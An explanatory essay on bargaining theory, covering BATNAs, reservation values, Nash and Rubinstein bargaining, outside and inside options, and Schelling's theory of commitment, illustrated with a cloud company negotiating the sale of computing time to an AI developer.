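# Alternatives and Commitments in Bargaining, with Evidence from AI Developers and States

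## What alternatives, reservation values and commitments are

Bargaining is when parties who could each gain from a deal try to settle its terms, as in house sales, wage rounds, lawsuit settlements and treaty negotiations. Each party prefers some agreement to none, but their interests conflict over how to divide the gains. The outcome depends partly on the parties' skill and patience. It also depends on their alternatives, which are what each could get without the deal, and on their commitments, which are steps a party takes to make itself unable to accept less than it demands. Both are sources of leverage, and a party can have one without the other.

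### From the bottom line to the BATNA

A party's BATNA, short for best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is the best course it can take if the current talks produce no deal. Roger Fisher and William Ury, of the Harvard Negotiation Project, coined the term in their bestselling handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981). Sebenius (2016), a negotiation scholar at Harvard Business School, points out in *BATNAs in Negotiation* that game theorists had already been using the idea in the form of "threat" or "disagreement" points, the payoffs that players get if they fail to agree.

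Fisher and Ury meant the BATNA to replace the "bottom line", the worst figure that a negotiator decides in advance to accept. They conceded that a bottom line makes it easier to resist pressure because it stays fixed. But they objected that this also prevents a negotiator from using what she learns during the talks, and that people tend to pick the figure arbitrarily and often too high. A family selling a house may agree on a minimum price that mostly reflects what they hope to get. Fisher and Ury would have the family ask instead what they will do if the house has not sold by a given date. They might rent it out, or keep it on the market for another year. The best of those options is the standard for judging an offer, and it changes when the facts change.

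Sebenius collects several misreadings of the term BATNA. A party's BATNA is very often a deal with somebody else, even though "alternative to a negotiated agreement" sounds like something other than a negotiation. It can also depend on the other side. A married couple, or a sole supplier and its only customer, will usually still be tied to each other after a failed round of talks. The best alternative for one of them may be to keep refusing and keep talking, for instance while delay drains the other's funds. Sebenius also considers it a confusion to say that a party has "no BATNA", because something follows every refusal, even if it is unemployment or jail.

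### A worked example: the price of computing time

The reservation value is the worst deal a party would still accept, and it follows from the value of the BATNA. Suppose a cloud company is negotiating to sell a block of computing time to an AI developer that wants to train a model. If the talks fail, the company can sell the block to another customer for $60m. It should therefore refuse any price below $60m and, if it can get no better, accept any price above. At exactly $60m it is indifferent. The cost of running the machines doesn't affect the comparison, because the company pays it whichever customer it serves.

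The developer can buy equivalent time from a rival supplier for $90m, but moving its data and adapting its software would cost another $10m, so the most it should pay is $100m. Negotiators can easily forget to add such switching costs to the rival's price. The legal scholar Russell Korobkin, in an article excerpted in *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010), gives the general rule that the price of the alternative is the reservation price only if the two things on offer are perfect substitutes. A buyer who could have another catering business for $190,000 might pay up to $200,000 for one he likes better, but no more than $180,000 for one he likes less.

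Any price between $60m and $100m leaves both companies at least as well off as no deal. This range is the zone of agreement. At $75m, the cloud company gets $15m more than it would elsewhere and the developer pays $25m less. At $90m, the gains are $30m and $10m. Both pairs add up to $40m, which is the surplus, the total the parties gain by making a deal. The price affects only how they divide it. The zone of agreement doesn't determine that division, but bargaining theory has formulas for it.

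If the rival supplier cuts its price to $75m, leaving would cost the developer $85m, so the zone shrinks to between $60m and $85m and the surplus falls to $25m. The developer would now reject a price of $90m, which it would have accepted the day before, even though the computing time and the two companies haven't changed. Both companies would still accept $80m, but the developer's gain at that price drops from $20m to $5m, so it has $15m less to lose by walking out.

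Parties can cause such shifts deliberately. Sebenius quotes the takeover lawyer Martin Lipton, who guessed that bringing in another bidder at the start is worth about 50 percent, compared with 1 or 2 percent for better haggling at the end. This is one practitioner's impression of company takeovers, where a second bidder can greatly change the outcome.

The example also shows the problem with a fixed bottom line. A cloud company that stuck to a $60m minimum would reject $58m paid a year early, even if early payment were worth $4m to it. If it compared the whole offer with its BATNA instead, it would see that the offer is worth $62m and accept it.

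If the rival went as low as $45m, leaving would cost the developer $55m, which is less than the cloud company can get from its other customer. Any price would then leave at least one of them worse off than its alternative, so they should end the talks without a deal. In *More Terms in Negotiation*, a set of MIT teaching notes, Rowe calls this a negative bargaining range and observes that there will be no settlement unless somebody's reservation point changes.

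From here on, "impasse" means that talks end without a deal even though a deal would have been better for all parties. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022), a review of research on failed talks, uses the term more broadly. It distinguishes "wanted", "forced" and "unwanted" impasses, and so includes talks that one or both sides were right to abandon. Schweinsberg's *How To Overcome Negotiation Impasses*, published by AMBA & BGA, cites an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, 55% of which ended without a deal, and a survey in which respondents said the same of 29% of their most recent negotiations. Some of these negotiations had no zone of agreement, so people miss a deal that would have suited both sides at most this often, and the true rate could be much lower.

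### When the alternative is uncertain

Few alternatives are as firm as a standing offer of $60m. Suppose the cloud company has no other customer lined up, and thinks it equally likely that it will later sell the block for $80m or for only $30m. The expected value of that alternative is

0.5 × $80m + 0.5 × $30m = $55m.

A risk-neutral seller, which cares only about the average result, has a reservation value of $55m. It should accept a guaranteed $57m, even though half the time it will later learn that it could have had $80m.

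Korobkin makes the same calculation for a lawsuit. A plaintiff with a 75% chance of winning $100,000 has an alternative worth $75,000 on average. Korobkin suggests he might still settle for $50,000, because a trial brings lawyers' fees and strain and because most people dislike risk. Fees lower the value of going to trial for any plaintiff. Risk aversion, which is a preference for a guaranteed sum over a gamble with the same average payoff, also lowers the reservation value, even when the gamble costs nothing to take.

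Economists represent risk aversion by giving money a utility that rises more and more slowly as the sum grows. If utility is, for example, the square root of the sum in millions of dollars, the cloud company's gamble has an average utility of (√80 + √30) / 2, or about 7.21. The certain sum with the same utility is 7.21 squared, or about $52m. This seller would give up about $3m of expected revenue to avoid the uncertainty.

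A risk-averse buyer, by contrast, will pay more than the expected cost of an uncertain alternative. Where both sides dislike risk, the zone of agreement widens at both ends. Korobkin points to an "egocentric bias" that narrows it, since litigants tend to read the same facts in their own favour. Suppose the plaintiff thinks a trial is worth $90,000 and the defendant expects to pay $60,000 in damages. If avoiding the expense and risk of trial is worth $10,000 to each, the plaintiff will accept no less than $80,000, the defendant will pay no more than $70,000, and they end up in court. If it is worth $20,000 to each, the plaintiff will accept as little as $70,000 and the defendant will pay up to $80,000, so they can settle.

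A party that can search for a better alternative also gives up the chance to do so when it agrees to a deal. Lax (1985), in *Optimal Search in Negotiation Analysis*, argued that the value of the search should determine the reservation price. Suppose the cloud company can approach new customers as often as it likes, at a cost of $5m each time, and each approach independently has an even chance of bringing an $80m or a $30m offer. If it holds out for $80m, it will need two approaches on average, which cost $10m, so searching is worth $70m. Its reservation value is now $70m, up from $55m when it could try only once. This assumes that the block keeps its value during the search, which is optimistic because computing time that goes unsold is lost.

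### Limits, targets and beliefs

People use the word "position" loosely in negotiation to mean a party's alternative, its reservation value, its target, or what the other side believes about any of these. The alternative is a course of action, such as buying from the rival supplier. The reservation value is a sum of money, and it can change while the alternative stays the same. If new software cut the developer's moving costs from $10m to $4m, its reservation value would fall from $100m to $94m even though the rival's price hadn't changed.

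A target is the result a party is aiming for, which for the cloud company might be $95m. Richard Shell, in a negotiation guide that Folberg and colleagues also excerpt, defines a goal as the highest result one can legitimately expect. He maintains that negotiators who focus on their bottom line tend to finish just above it, while those with higher but realistic goals do better. This supports having a target, but not treating it as a limit. A cloud company that rejects $85m because it had hoped for $95m, and then sells to its other customer for $60m, ends up $25m worse off. Folberg and colleagues report a similar later conclusion by Korobkin, that high aspirations may improve the result but increase the risk of reaching no agreement.

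Beliefs matter because neither side can see the other's limit. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School advises negotiators to work out their own BATNA, target and reservation point, and then to estimate their counterpart's. A negotiator can be right about the other side's alternative and still misjudge its reservation value. The cloud company may know the rival's price exactly but underestimate the developer's cost of moving. If it then puts the developer's limit at $92m, it will ask for less than it could have got. Overestimating the limit is more dangerous, because a cloud company that puts it at $110m and holds out for $105m will lose the sale, and with it a surplus of $40m. A party can also benefit from the other side's false belief. If the developer wrongly thinks the cloud company has another offer at $80m, it may never bid lower.

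### Commitment, threat and promise

A commitment is a step that makes a party unable to depart later from a stated position, or worse off if it does. A shopper who goes to a flea market with $40 in cash and no card cannot pay $50 for a lamp. Once the stallholder has seen inside her purse, he can only accept $40 or lose the sale. If she had brought a card and only said that she would pay no more than $40, he could have waited for her to change her mind. Her alternative, trying the other stalls, is the same in both cases.

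A threat is a stated intention to harm the other side depending on what it does, as when a tenant tells her landlord that she will report the broken boiler to the city unless he mends it by Friday. A promise is a stated intention to benefit the other side, with the same kind of condition. For example, a father tells his daughter that he will take her to the cinema if she tidies her room. Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, that a threat is a burden to the person who made it if it fails, because he then has to carry it out, while a promise is a burden if it succeeds.

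In both cases the speaker may later prefer to back out, and a listener who expects that will ignore what was said. The landlord may think his tenant won't want the bother of complaining. The daughter may remember that her father didn't follow through last Saturday. Commitments help solve this problem. If the father has already bought the cinema tickets, for example, his daughter has better reason to believe him.

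Saying that one will use one's BATNA is only sometimes a threat in this difficult sense. With the rival's price at $90m, the developer can say that it will go elsewhere if the cloud company insists on more than $100m, which simply describes what it would want to do anyway. If it says that it will leave at any price above $70m, the cloud company has reason to doubt it, since leaving over a price of $71m would cost the developer $29m. To be believed, the developer would have to bind itself in some way that the cloud company can see. The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for doing so in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), arguing that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself.

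Suppose the developer commits to paying no more than $70m, say through a spending cap that its board cannot lift in time. The two companies can then agree only on a price between $60m and $70m, which gives the developer most of the surplus. But if the cloud company has meanwhile committed to accepting no less than $80m, no price satisfies both commitments, and the companies lose the $40m surplus that a deal would have produced.

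Better alternatives are not always an advantage either. Sebenius gives the example of someone who lets a spouse know that an excellent replacement is available if their talks go badly. He adds that a party can strengthen its bargaining position by making its own alternative worse, because this makes its willingness to fight more credible. The effects of better alternatives and firmer commitments therefore vary, and the question for both theory and evidence is when they change the terms of a deal and when they prevent one.

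## Theory: how alternatives divide the gains from a deal

In the computing-time example, the two companies could settle on any price between $60m and $100m. In their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recall that economists long attributed such choices to a vague "bargaining ability". The mathematician John Nash instead derived a definite answer from the parties' preferences and what each would get without a deal. Later work showed that the answer also depends on how a party gets its alternative, so the same $60m can raise the price a lot or not at all.

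### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two rational parties who know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. He measured what a deal is worth to each of them by its utility, and compared this with the party's disagreement payoff, which is the utility it receives if they reach no agreement. He didn't model the offers and replies. He listed some properties that a reasonable outcome should have:

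- No other available deal would be better for both parties.
- If the parties' situations are identical, they gain equally.
- The units of utility make no difference. Doubling all of one party's utility numbers describes the same preferences, so it shouldn't change the deal.
- If some deals that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable, they still choose the same deal as before.

Nash proved that only one rule has all these properties. The parties choose the deal with the largest product of gains,

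(u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2),

where u1 and u2 are their utilities from the deal and d1 and d2 are their disagreement payoffs.

The proof starts by rescaling each party's units, which are arbitrary, so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of exactly 1. No available deal can then have gains that total more than 2, because a lottery between such a deal and (1, 1) could produce a product above 1. The available deals therefore all fit inside a larger, symmetric set of real and imaginary deals whose gains also total at most 2. From that set the parties must choose (1, 1), since it is the only deal that splits the gains equally and wastes nothing. Removing the imaginary deals leaves (1, 1) available, so the parties still choose it.

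The rule becomes simple when the parties divide a sum of money S and care only about the average amount they receive. If party 1 gets x, the product is (x − d1) × (S − x − d2). This is largest when the two gains are equal, which gives

x = (S + d1 − d2) / 2.

Each party receives its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus. If the two companies treat their alternatives as disagreement payoffs, they agree on a price of $80m and gain $20m each. When the rival supplier's price cut lowers the developer's limit from $100m to $85m, the agreed price falls to $72.5m. The developer thus gains half of the $15m improvement in its alternative.

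When two parties can't pay each other money, their gains need not look equal. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small goods. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Bill hands over the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because he has no money to offer instead. If the units were dollars and the two had cash, Bill could keep the ball and pay Jack, and each would gain $9.

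Attitudes to risk also affect the division. Suppose two parties divide 100 and would get nothing without a deal. Party 1's utility is the square root of its share, x, while party 2's utility equals its share, 100 − x. The product of their utilities, √x × (100 − x), is largest at x = 33.3, so the risk-averse party gets only a third.

Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, treats Nash's solution purely as a prediction about self-interested people, not as a standard of fairness. He adds that nobody can judge whether Nash's properties are reasonable without some idea of the negotiating procedure.

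### Taking turns to make offers

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), Ariel Rubinstein analysed a procedure in which two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum, with no limit on the number of rounds. Money received one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same money now. Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies in which neither party relies on a threat that it would not want to carry out when the time came.

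*ECO2030* (Osborne 2018), a set of lecture slides, builds up to the solution from shorter games, in which the split is lopsided because one party makes the final offer. If party 1 can make a single offer and the talks then end, it can keep the whole 100, since party 2 gets nothing by refusing. If party 2 can reply with one final offer, it can refuse and take all 100 in the next round. With δ = 0.9, that 100 is worth 90 today, so party 1 has to offer 90 and keeps only 10.

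With no final round, a party that refuses an offer simply becomes the proposer. The current proposer must therefore offer what the other would get by proposing one round later. If the proposer's share is x, the other party's is δx, so

x + δx = 100, and x = 100 / (1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6 and the other party 47.4. With δ = 0.99, the shares are 50.3 and 49.7. As the rounds become very short, the shares approach 50 each, which is Nash's division for two parties with no alternatives.

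Patience gives a party leverage even when neither party has an alternative to the deal. If the discount factor δ is 0.99 for party 1 and 0.98 for party 2, party 1 gets about 67% of the gains when it makes the opening offer.

In Rubinstein's equilibrium the parties agree at once, so the model cannot explain long disputes. The model also depends on there being only two parties. Osborne notes that if three or more parties must all consent, every possible division can be an equilibrium.

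### Alternatives that require leaving

Now suppose party 1 has an outside option, a payoff it can get only by leaving the talks for good. Shaked and Sutton (1984), in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied a version in which a firm bargains with its workers but can, with some friction, switch to unemployed outsiders. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected models of alternating offers to Nash's formula. This connection helps settle what should count as a disagreement payoff.

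Suppose two parties bargain over a sum of 100, both have δ = 0.99, and party 1 has an outside option worth 30. If party 1 refuses party 2's offer, it can leave with 30 or stay and make a counter-offer that will bring it about 50, so it would rather stay. Party 2 knows this and has no reason to improve its offer when party 1 threatens to leave. The parties split the sum almost equally, as they would if the option didn't exist.

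If the option is worth 60, party 1 would leave rather than accept 50, so party 2 must offer at least 60. It doesn't need to offer more. If party 1 turned down 60 to make its own proposal, party 2 could expect to keep 40 by waiting another round. That 40 would be worth 39.6 to party 2 when party 1 made its proposal, so party 1 could claim at most 60.4. Because the 60.4 would come one round later, it is worth only 59.8 today, and party 1 does better by taking the 60.

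Economists call this the outside option principle. An outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than its holder would get without it, in which case the holder gets exactly its value. The table compares the principle with Nash's formula when the rounds are very short and party 2's alternative is worth nothing.

| Party 1's alternative | Shares if it is a disagreement payoff | Shares if it is an outside option |
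|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 30 | 65 and 35 | 50 and 50 |
| 50 | 75 and 25 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 | 80 and 20 | 60 and 40 |
| 80 | 90 and 10 | 80 and 20 |

Under Nash's formula, improving party 1's alternative by 10 always adds 5 to its share. Under the outside option principle, the same improvement adds nothing while the alternative is worth 50 or less, and adds the full 10 above that. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested these two predictions in the laboratory.

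Applying the principle to the computing-time example requires knowing what the deal is worth compared with talking forever. Suppose the training run is worth $150m to the developer, and neither company earns anything from the block while they talk. Equal division gives a price of $75m. The cloud company would get only $60m from its other customer, and the developer would gain only $50m by going to the rival, so neither wants to leave. The rival's price cut lowers the developer's cost of leaving from $100m to $85m, which raises its gain from leaving to $65m. This is still less than the $75m it gains from the deal, so the price stays at $75m. The developer's alternative lowers the price only if leaving would cost it less than $75m.

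The principle is a good starting point for face-to-face talks between two parties, but it isn't a general law about alternatives because it depends on the order of moves. In the version above, a party can leave only after hearing an offer, so the other side has a last chance to keep it from leaving. The survey by Binmore and colleagues reports that if a party can instead leave right after the other side rejects its offer, there are several equilibria. In some, the other side believes the party's claim that its offer is final, and in others it doesn't. The survey compares this to deals made quickly over the telephone. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* describes another exception, in which a worker with a better offer from elsewhere reopens talks with her employer and can leave whenever either side rejects a proposal. If both are patient enough, any wage from the outside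 offer up to the whole net surplus is possible, and she sometimes leaves.

### Payoffs that arrive during the talks

An inside option is a payoff that a party keeps receiving while the talks go on without a deal. Unlike an outside option, it affects the terms even when it is small. Suppose party 1 earns an income during the talks that would be worth 30 in total if they never ended. Each time it refuses an offer, it collects another round of this income. Refusing therefore costs it less, and party 2 has to offer more to make it accept. If x is party 1's share when it proposes and y its share when party 2 proposes, the two conditions are

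y = δx + (1 − δ) × 30

100 − x = δ × (100 − y).

The first condition makes party 1 indifferent between accepting y and waiting, and the second does the same for party 2. Together they give x = (100 + 30δ) / (1 + δ). As δ approaches 1, x approaches 65, which is party 1's share in Nash's division when its disagreement payoff is 30. Party 1 collects the income in every round of delay, whereas it could collect an outside option of 30 only by leaving the negotiation, which it doesn't want to do.

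In the computing-time example, suppose the cloud company can rent out the idle machines by the hour during the talks, and that this would be worth $20m if the talks went on forever. The price then rises from $75m to $85m. The $60m offer from another customer had no effect on the price.

An alternative can also matter because something might end the talks against both parties' wishes. A regulator might forbid the deal, or a key negotiator might resign. Osborne shows that if delay costs nothing but there is a small chance of breakdown after each refusal, the parties equally divide the surplus over what they would get after a breakdown. An alternative worth 30 then gives party 1 a share of 65 again, because any refusal might force it to take its alternative.

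Most talks involve both impatience and some risk of collapse. The survey by Binmore and colleagues gives a formula for the disagreement payoff in this case,

d = λb / (λ + ρ),

where b is what the party gets after a breakdown, λ is the rate at which breakdowns occur and ρ is the rate at which the party discounts the future. If λ and ρ are equal, an alternative worth 30 counts as 15. Two equally patient parties, one of which has this alternative and the other none, would then divide 100 into 57.5 and 42.5.

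Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, explains equal division differently, with the parties themselves causing the risk of breakdown. Each chooses how tough to be, and being tougher brings a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. A party with the larger share would lose more from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough, and this moves the shares toward equality. In his simplest example, the talks fail half the time even though both parties know everything about each other.

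Whatever a party would receive next month if the talks were still going on is an inside option. For a striker, this might be strike pay or wages from casual work, and for her employer, income from selling existing stock. The survey uses such payoffs as the disagreement point in wage talks during a strike. A permanent job elsewhere is an outside option, because taking it ends her part in the dispute. It should affect the wage only if it is better than what she expects from a settlement, or if she may be forced to take it because the firm could close. An old contract that stays in force during renegotiation is an inside option for both sides, and its terms matter even if neither side would walk away.

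### Threats that change the disagreement payoffs

So far the disagreement payoffs have been fixed. Nash's 1950 paper assumes that neither party can affect the other without its consent, which rules out strikes and sanctions. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) drops this assumption. In its model, each party first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. These threats determine the disagreement payoffs, and the parties then bargain over the division.

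Party 1's share is (S + d1 − d2) / 2, so only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters. Reducing the other side's disagreement payoff by 20 is as useful as raising one's own by 20. Suppose the parties are dividing 100 and would get 30 and 20 without a deal, so they settle on 55 and 45. Party 1 then threatens that, if there is no deal, it will take an action that reduces its own payoff by 10 and party 2's by 20. The disagreement payoffs become 20 and 0, and the division becomes 60 and 40. Party 1 gains 5, half the difference between the two reductions, even though its own alternative has become worse. If the action reduced both payoffs by the same amount, the threat would not change the division.

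Party 2 may have a threat of its own. If it can make party 1 lose 15 while losing 5 itself, the disagreement payoffs fall to 5 and −5 and the agreed split returns to 55 and 45. Neither party has gained from the exchange of threats, but together they now lose 100 if they fail to agree, up from 50. This is harmless in Nash's theory, where the parties always reach agreement, but real parties sometimes don't, so for them it is the most worrying part of the theory.

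The theory also assumes that the parties believe the threats. If the talks fail in the example, carrying out the threat would leave party 1 with 20 instead of 30, so party 2 can ignore the threat unless party 1 has bound itself to carry it out. Party 2 must also believe that agreeing will prevent the harm, or it has no reason to concede. Nash assumed that threats were binding and that the parties could enforce any agreement they reached. Binmore objects that announcing a commitment is not the same as making one, and that a theory that allows commitments should explain what enforces them.

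Later versions of the threat game confirm that this assumption matters. *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (Houba and Bolt, 1997) models the bargaining as alternating offers, both with and without binding threats, and its results match Nash's only under further assumptions. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) lets the payoffs in each round of disagreement depend on what the parties do in that round, and finds that there can be many equilibria. But *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) extends Nash's reasoning to parties who interact repeatedly and can sign contracts, and finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there. His theory is therefore more plausible for long relationships than for a single encounter.

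A threat against an outside option works differently. Cutting party 2's outside option from 30 to 10 changes nothing, since party 2 wouldn't have given up a share of 50 to take it. Cutting it from 60 to 40 reduces party 2's share from 60 to 50.

### Spending on alternatives

If a better alternative brings a larger share, parties have a reason to spend money on getting one. Suppose two parties divide 100 by Nash's formula, and each can raise its disagreement payoff from 0 to 20 at a cost of 8. If only one invests, it gets 60 and keeps 52 after the cost, while the other gets 40. If both invest, each gets 50, the same as if neither had, and keeps 42. Each party is better off investing whatever the other does, but when both invest they lose 16 in total. Under the outside option principle, neither would invest, because an alternative worth 20 would not affect the division.

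Aköz, Anbarcı and Rong (2018), in *Preemptive Offers versus Counter Offers with Investments in Fallback Positions*, analyse one side's investment in its fallback position. Their main example is a professor who visits other universities to attract a job offer that her own university will have to match. The visits take up her time and add nothing to the value of her staying. They see the same pattern in arms races and spending on lawsuits.

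In their model, the university can avoid the waste by making an offer before she starts looking. Suppose her staying creates a surplus of 100. Her current fallback is worth 20, and she could raise it to 50 at a cost of 10. If the university waits and matches the outside offer, it pays 50, of which she keeps 40 after her costs. If it offers 40 at the start, she is just as well off and has no reason to look. The university then keeps 60 instead of 50, so the side that makes the early offer gets the whole saving.

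This works less well when the university doesn't know how good her fallback is. An offer high enough for a professor with excellent prospects overpays one with poor prospects. An unsure university may therefore prefer to wait and match outside offers if she can easily look for them, in which case the waste isn't avoided. Aköz and colleagues also describe work by Anbarcı, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), who compared several rules for dividing a surplus between two similarly placed parties that can arm themselves. Both parties did best under the rule that gave threats the least weight, because it gave them the least reason to arm.

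These models assume that the investment adds nothing to the total. But searching for alternatives can create value as well as redistribute it, for example when a seller finds a second bidder who values the asset more than the first does.

### Alternatives that change during the talks

A job candidate waiting to hear from another employer has an alternative that may be worth more or less next week. McClellan (2024), in *Dynamic Outside Options and Optimal Negotiation Strategies*, studies such cases, where one party, the principal, can commit to a negotiating strategy and the value of the other party's outside option changes over time. When the other party is tempted to leave, the principal's best strategy is to promise it a gradually larger share and more time to explore the option.

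The principal is worse off when the other party has a better outside option. But the principal gains, and demands more, if that option tends to improve over time or varies more. This is probably because waiting is then worth more to the other party, so the principal can offer time in place of some other concessions. An employer who gives a candidate another two weeks may be able to offer a lower salary than one who insists on an answer today.

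### When the parties' limits are private

In most of these models, both sides know each other's alternatives and reach a deal whenever one is worth making. They can miss such deals when alternatives, and therefore reservation values, are private. Suppose the cloud company can get $60m elsewhere and knows only that the developer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $60m and $140m. If it can name one final price, its best choice is $100m. A lower price would sell more often but earn too little each time. Half the time, the developer's limit is below $100m and the talks end in impasse.

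A better alternative can make a deal less likely. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) gives the example of Bo, who can suggest one place for dinner to a friend. Fast food is worth 0.3 to Bo, and his friend has a 90% chance of accepting it. Sushi is worth 0.9, but the chance is only 20%. If Bo gets nothing when his friend refuses, he should suggest fast food, which has an expected value of 0.27 against 0.18 for sushi. If he instead has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, the expected values become 0.29 for fast food and 0.34 for sushi, so he should suggest sushi. The chance that they eat together falls from 90% to 20%, although Bo would enjoy either restaurant more than the frozen meal.

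In the cloud company's case, a better procedure than a single final offer could save the lost deals. Everyone knows that the company's limit is $60m, so a rule that fixed the price there would lead to a sale every time. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that this is not possible when the buyer's and seller's limits are both private, independent and drawn from overlapping ranges, so that neither party can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. No procedure can then secure every worthwhile deal if both parties take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises them.

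Each party gains by misstating its limit. A buyer will understate the most it can pay unless its statement has no effect on the price it pays. Both parties would tell the truth if the buyer paid the seller's stated limit and the seller received the buyer's stated limit. But if the seller's limit were $60m and the buyer's were $100m, the buyer would pay $60m, the seller would receive $100m, and somebody else would have to supply the missing $40m. The parties couldn't raise it through an entry fee, because those who expected to gain little would stay away. Without the subsidy, at least one party has a reason to misstate its limit, and this sometimes prevents a deal that both would have wanted.

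This result requires the ranges to overlap. If everyone knows that the seller's limit is below $65m and the buyer's is above it, the two can trade at $65m.

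## Theory: how binding oneself changes the deal, and when it prevents one

In Rubinstein's model, a party gains nothing by announcing that it will never accept less than 60 out of 100, because the other side knows that it would settle for about 50. Thomas Schelling studied what happens when a party can make such an announcement true. In a 1993 note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he had the idea as a graduate student, while reading reviews of the founding book on game theory, and then saw it used during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The idea also changed game theory. Myerson notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build the modern theory, credited Schelling with first pointing out the importance of being able to make firm commitments.

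### Why no price is stable on its own

Schelling's main example is a house worth $20,000 to its only interested buyer. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $15,000. If she insists on $18,000, the buyer can correctly reply that she would rather take $17,000 than lose the sale. But if he refuses to pay $19,000, she can correctly reply that he would rather pay it than lose the house. At every price between $15,000 and $20,000, at least one of them would give way if necessary, and the other knows it. Schelling concluded that there is "no resting place". Each concedes only when they expect that the other will not, and that expectation depends on what the other expects.

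The buyer can escape this by changing his own incentives. In Schelling's example, he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house, and if the bet works, the buyer never pays the penalty. Any penalty above $4,000 would do, since that is the most he could gain by paying more than $16,000.

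Lying about his limit would be less convincing, because the truth is usually easier to prove than a falsehood. The buyer could truly lower his limit to $16,000 by making the house less valuable to himself, for instance by moving his business away from it, but he would then gain nothing by buying at that price. The bet lowers what he will pay without lowering what the house is worth to him.

The bet works only if the seller sees and understands it. Otherwise, she may hold out for $18,000 and lose a buyer who can no longer pay it. The buyer must also be unable to undo the bet, and must make it before she makes an incompatible commitment. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as binding. If the parties know each other's limits, the first to name a price with these words wins. But if they bargain by post, each may sign a binding letter before the other's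 arrives, and then there is no sale. A party who cannot receive messages has an advantage here, because nothing the other side writes can deter him from committing.

A commitment can also prevent a deal. A buyer who bound himself to pay no more than $14,000 would lose the house, because the seller will not accept less than $15,000. He may not know her limit when he chooses the figure.

### Ways to bind oneself

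The bet is a contract with a third party, and Schelling points out that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from it. If the third party refuses, she will sell for $16,000 and he will collect nothing, so he gains by agreeing. The buyer and seller can then negotiate the price again. The buyer could make this harder by betting with many people at once. Schelling also imagines firms that specialise in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating them.

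A party can instead send an agent with instructions he cannot change. An American official negotiating tariffs is in a strong position if the law fixes his terms and Congress will not meet in time to amend it. An official with full discretion might have to give way, because the other government knows that he can. An agent may also have different incentives from the person he represents. A motorist who threatens to sue over a small accident may be bluffing, but an insurance company's threat is more credible because the company has to think of its reputation in later cases.

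Public statements bind negotiators by making concessions embarrassing. Schelling describes union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60. They persuade their members that the firm can pay $2, and even that any negotiator who fails to get close to $2 is incompetent. The leaders may then lose their jobs if they accept much less, and the employer knows it. This tactic requires an audience that can see both the original demand and the final terms. An employer with no audience of its own may therefore insist on secret talks, and if both sides fear a deadlock, they may agree on secrecy.

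*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, describes international talks as a game on two levels, in which leaders bargain with each other and then need their own legislatures, parties or voters to approve the result. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a leader's "win-set". Suppose two governments are dividing 100, and the first one's legislature will reject any share below 55 while the second one's will accept 30. Any deal must then give the first government between 55 and 70. A leader who didn't need the legislature's approval would have a weaker claim to a share that large.

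But if the second legislature also insists on 55, the talks fail, even though both leaders would have signed an equal division. Putnam also warned of "involuntary defection", in which a leader signs in good faith and then cannot get the agreement approved. A home audience that strengthens a negotiator's demand can therefore make it less certain that she can deliver the deal.

Reputation can bind a party that has other negotiations to think about. A union that deals with many plants can say that a concession at one would cost it money at all the others. A firm with a single plant and a single union cannot make the same argument, so the union has the advantage. Reputation with the other party can also matter. If the two expect to bargain again, either can refuse a small concession on the ground that it would look weak in the next round.

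Finally, a party can tie its demand to a principle. Schelling doubts that anyone could convincingly commit to a wage of $2.07½, since $2.02¼ would do nearly as well. A demand that wages rise with the cost of living could produce the same figure and be much easier to defend. The other side can also see that abandoning this demand would weaken the principle in later negotiations.

Conceding makes a party look less firm in future, so a party that wants to concede needs an excuse. The other side can help by interpreting the original commitment so that the new terms don't break it. For example, if a union has committed itself to a pay rise based on "productivity", the employer may propose a different way of measuring productivity. A vaguer commitment is easier to reinterpret, so it is worth less from the start.

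Threats need the same kind of support. Schelling recommends dividing a large threat into small ones. Aid recipients may doubt a government's threat to end all foreign aid over any misuse of funds. A threat to cut the aid a little after each misuse is more plausible, and the early cuts make the later ones more credible. The threatened party can defend itself by acting first, or by binding itself to act, because a threat can then no longer deter it.

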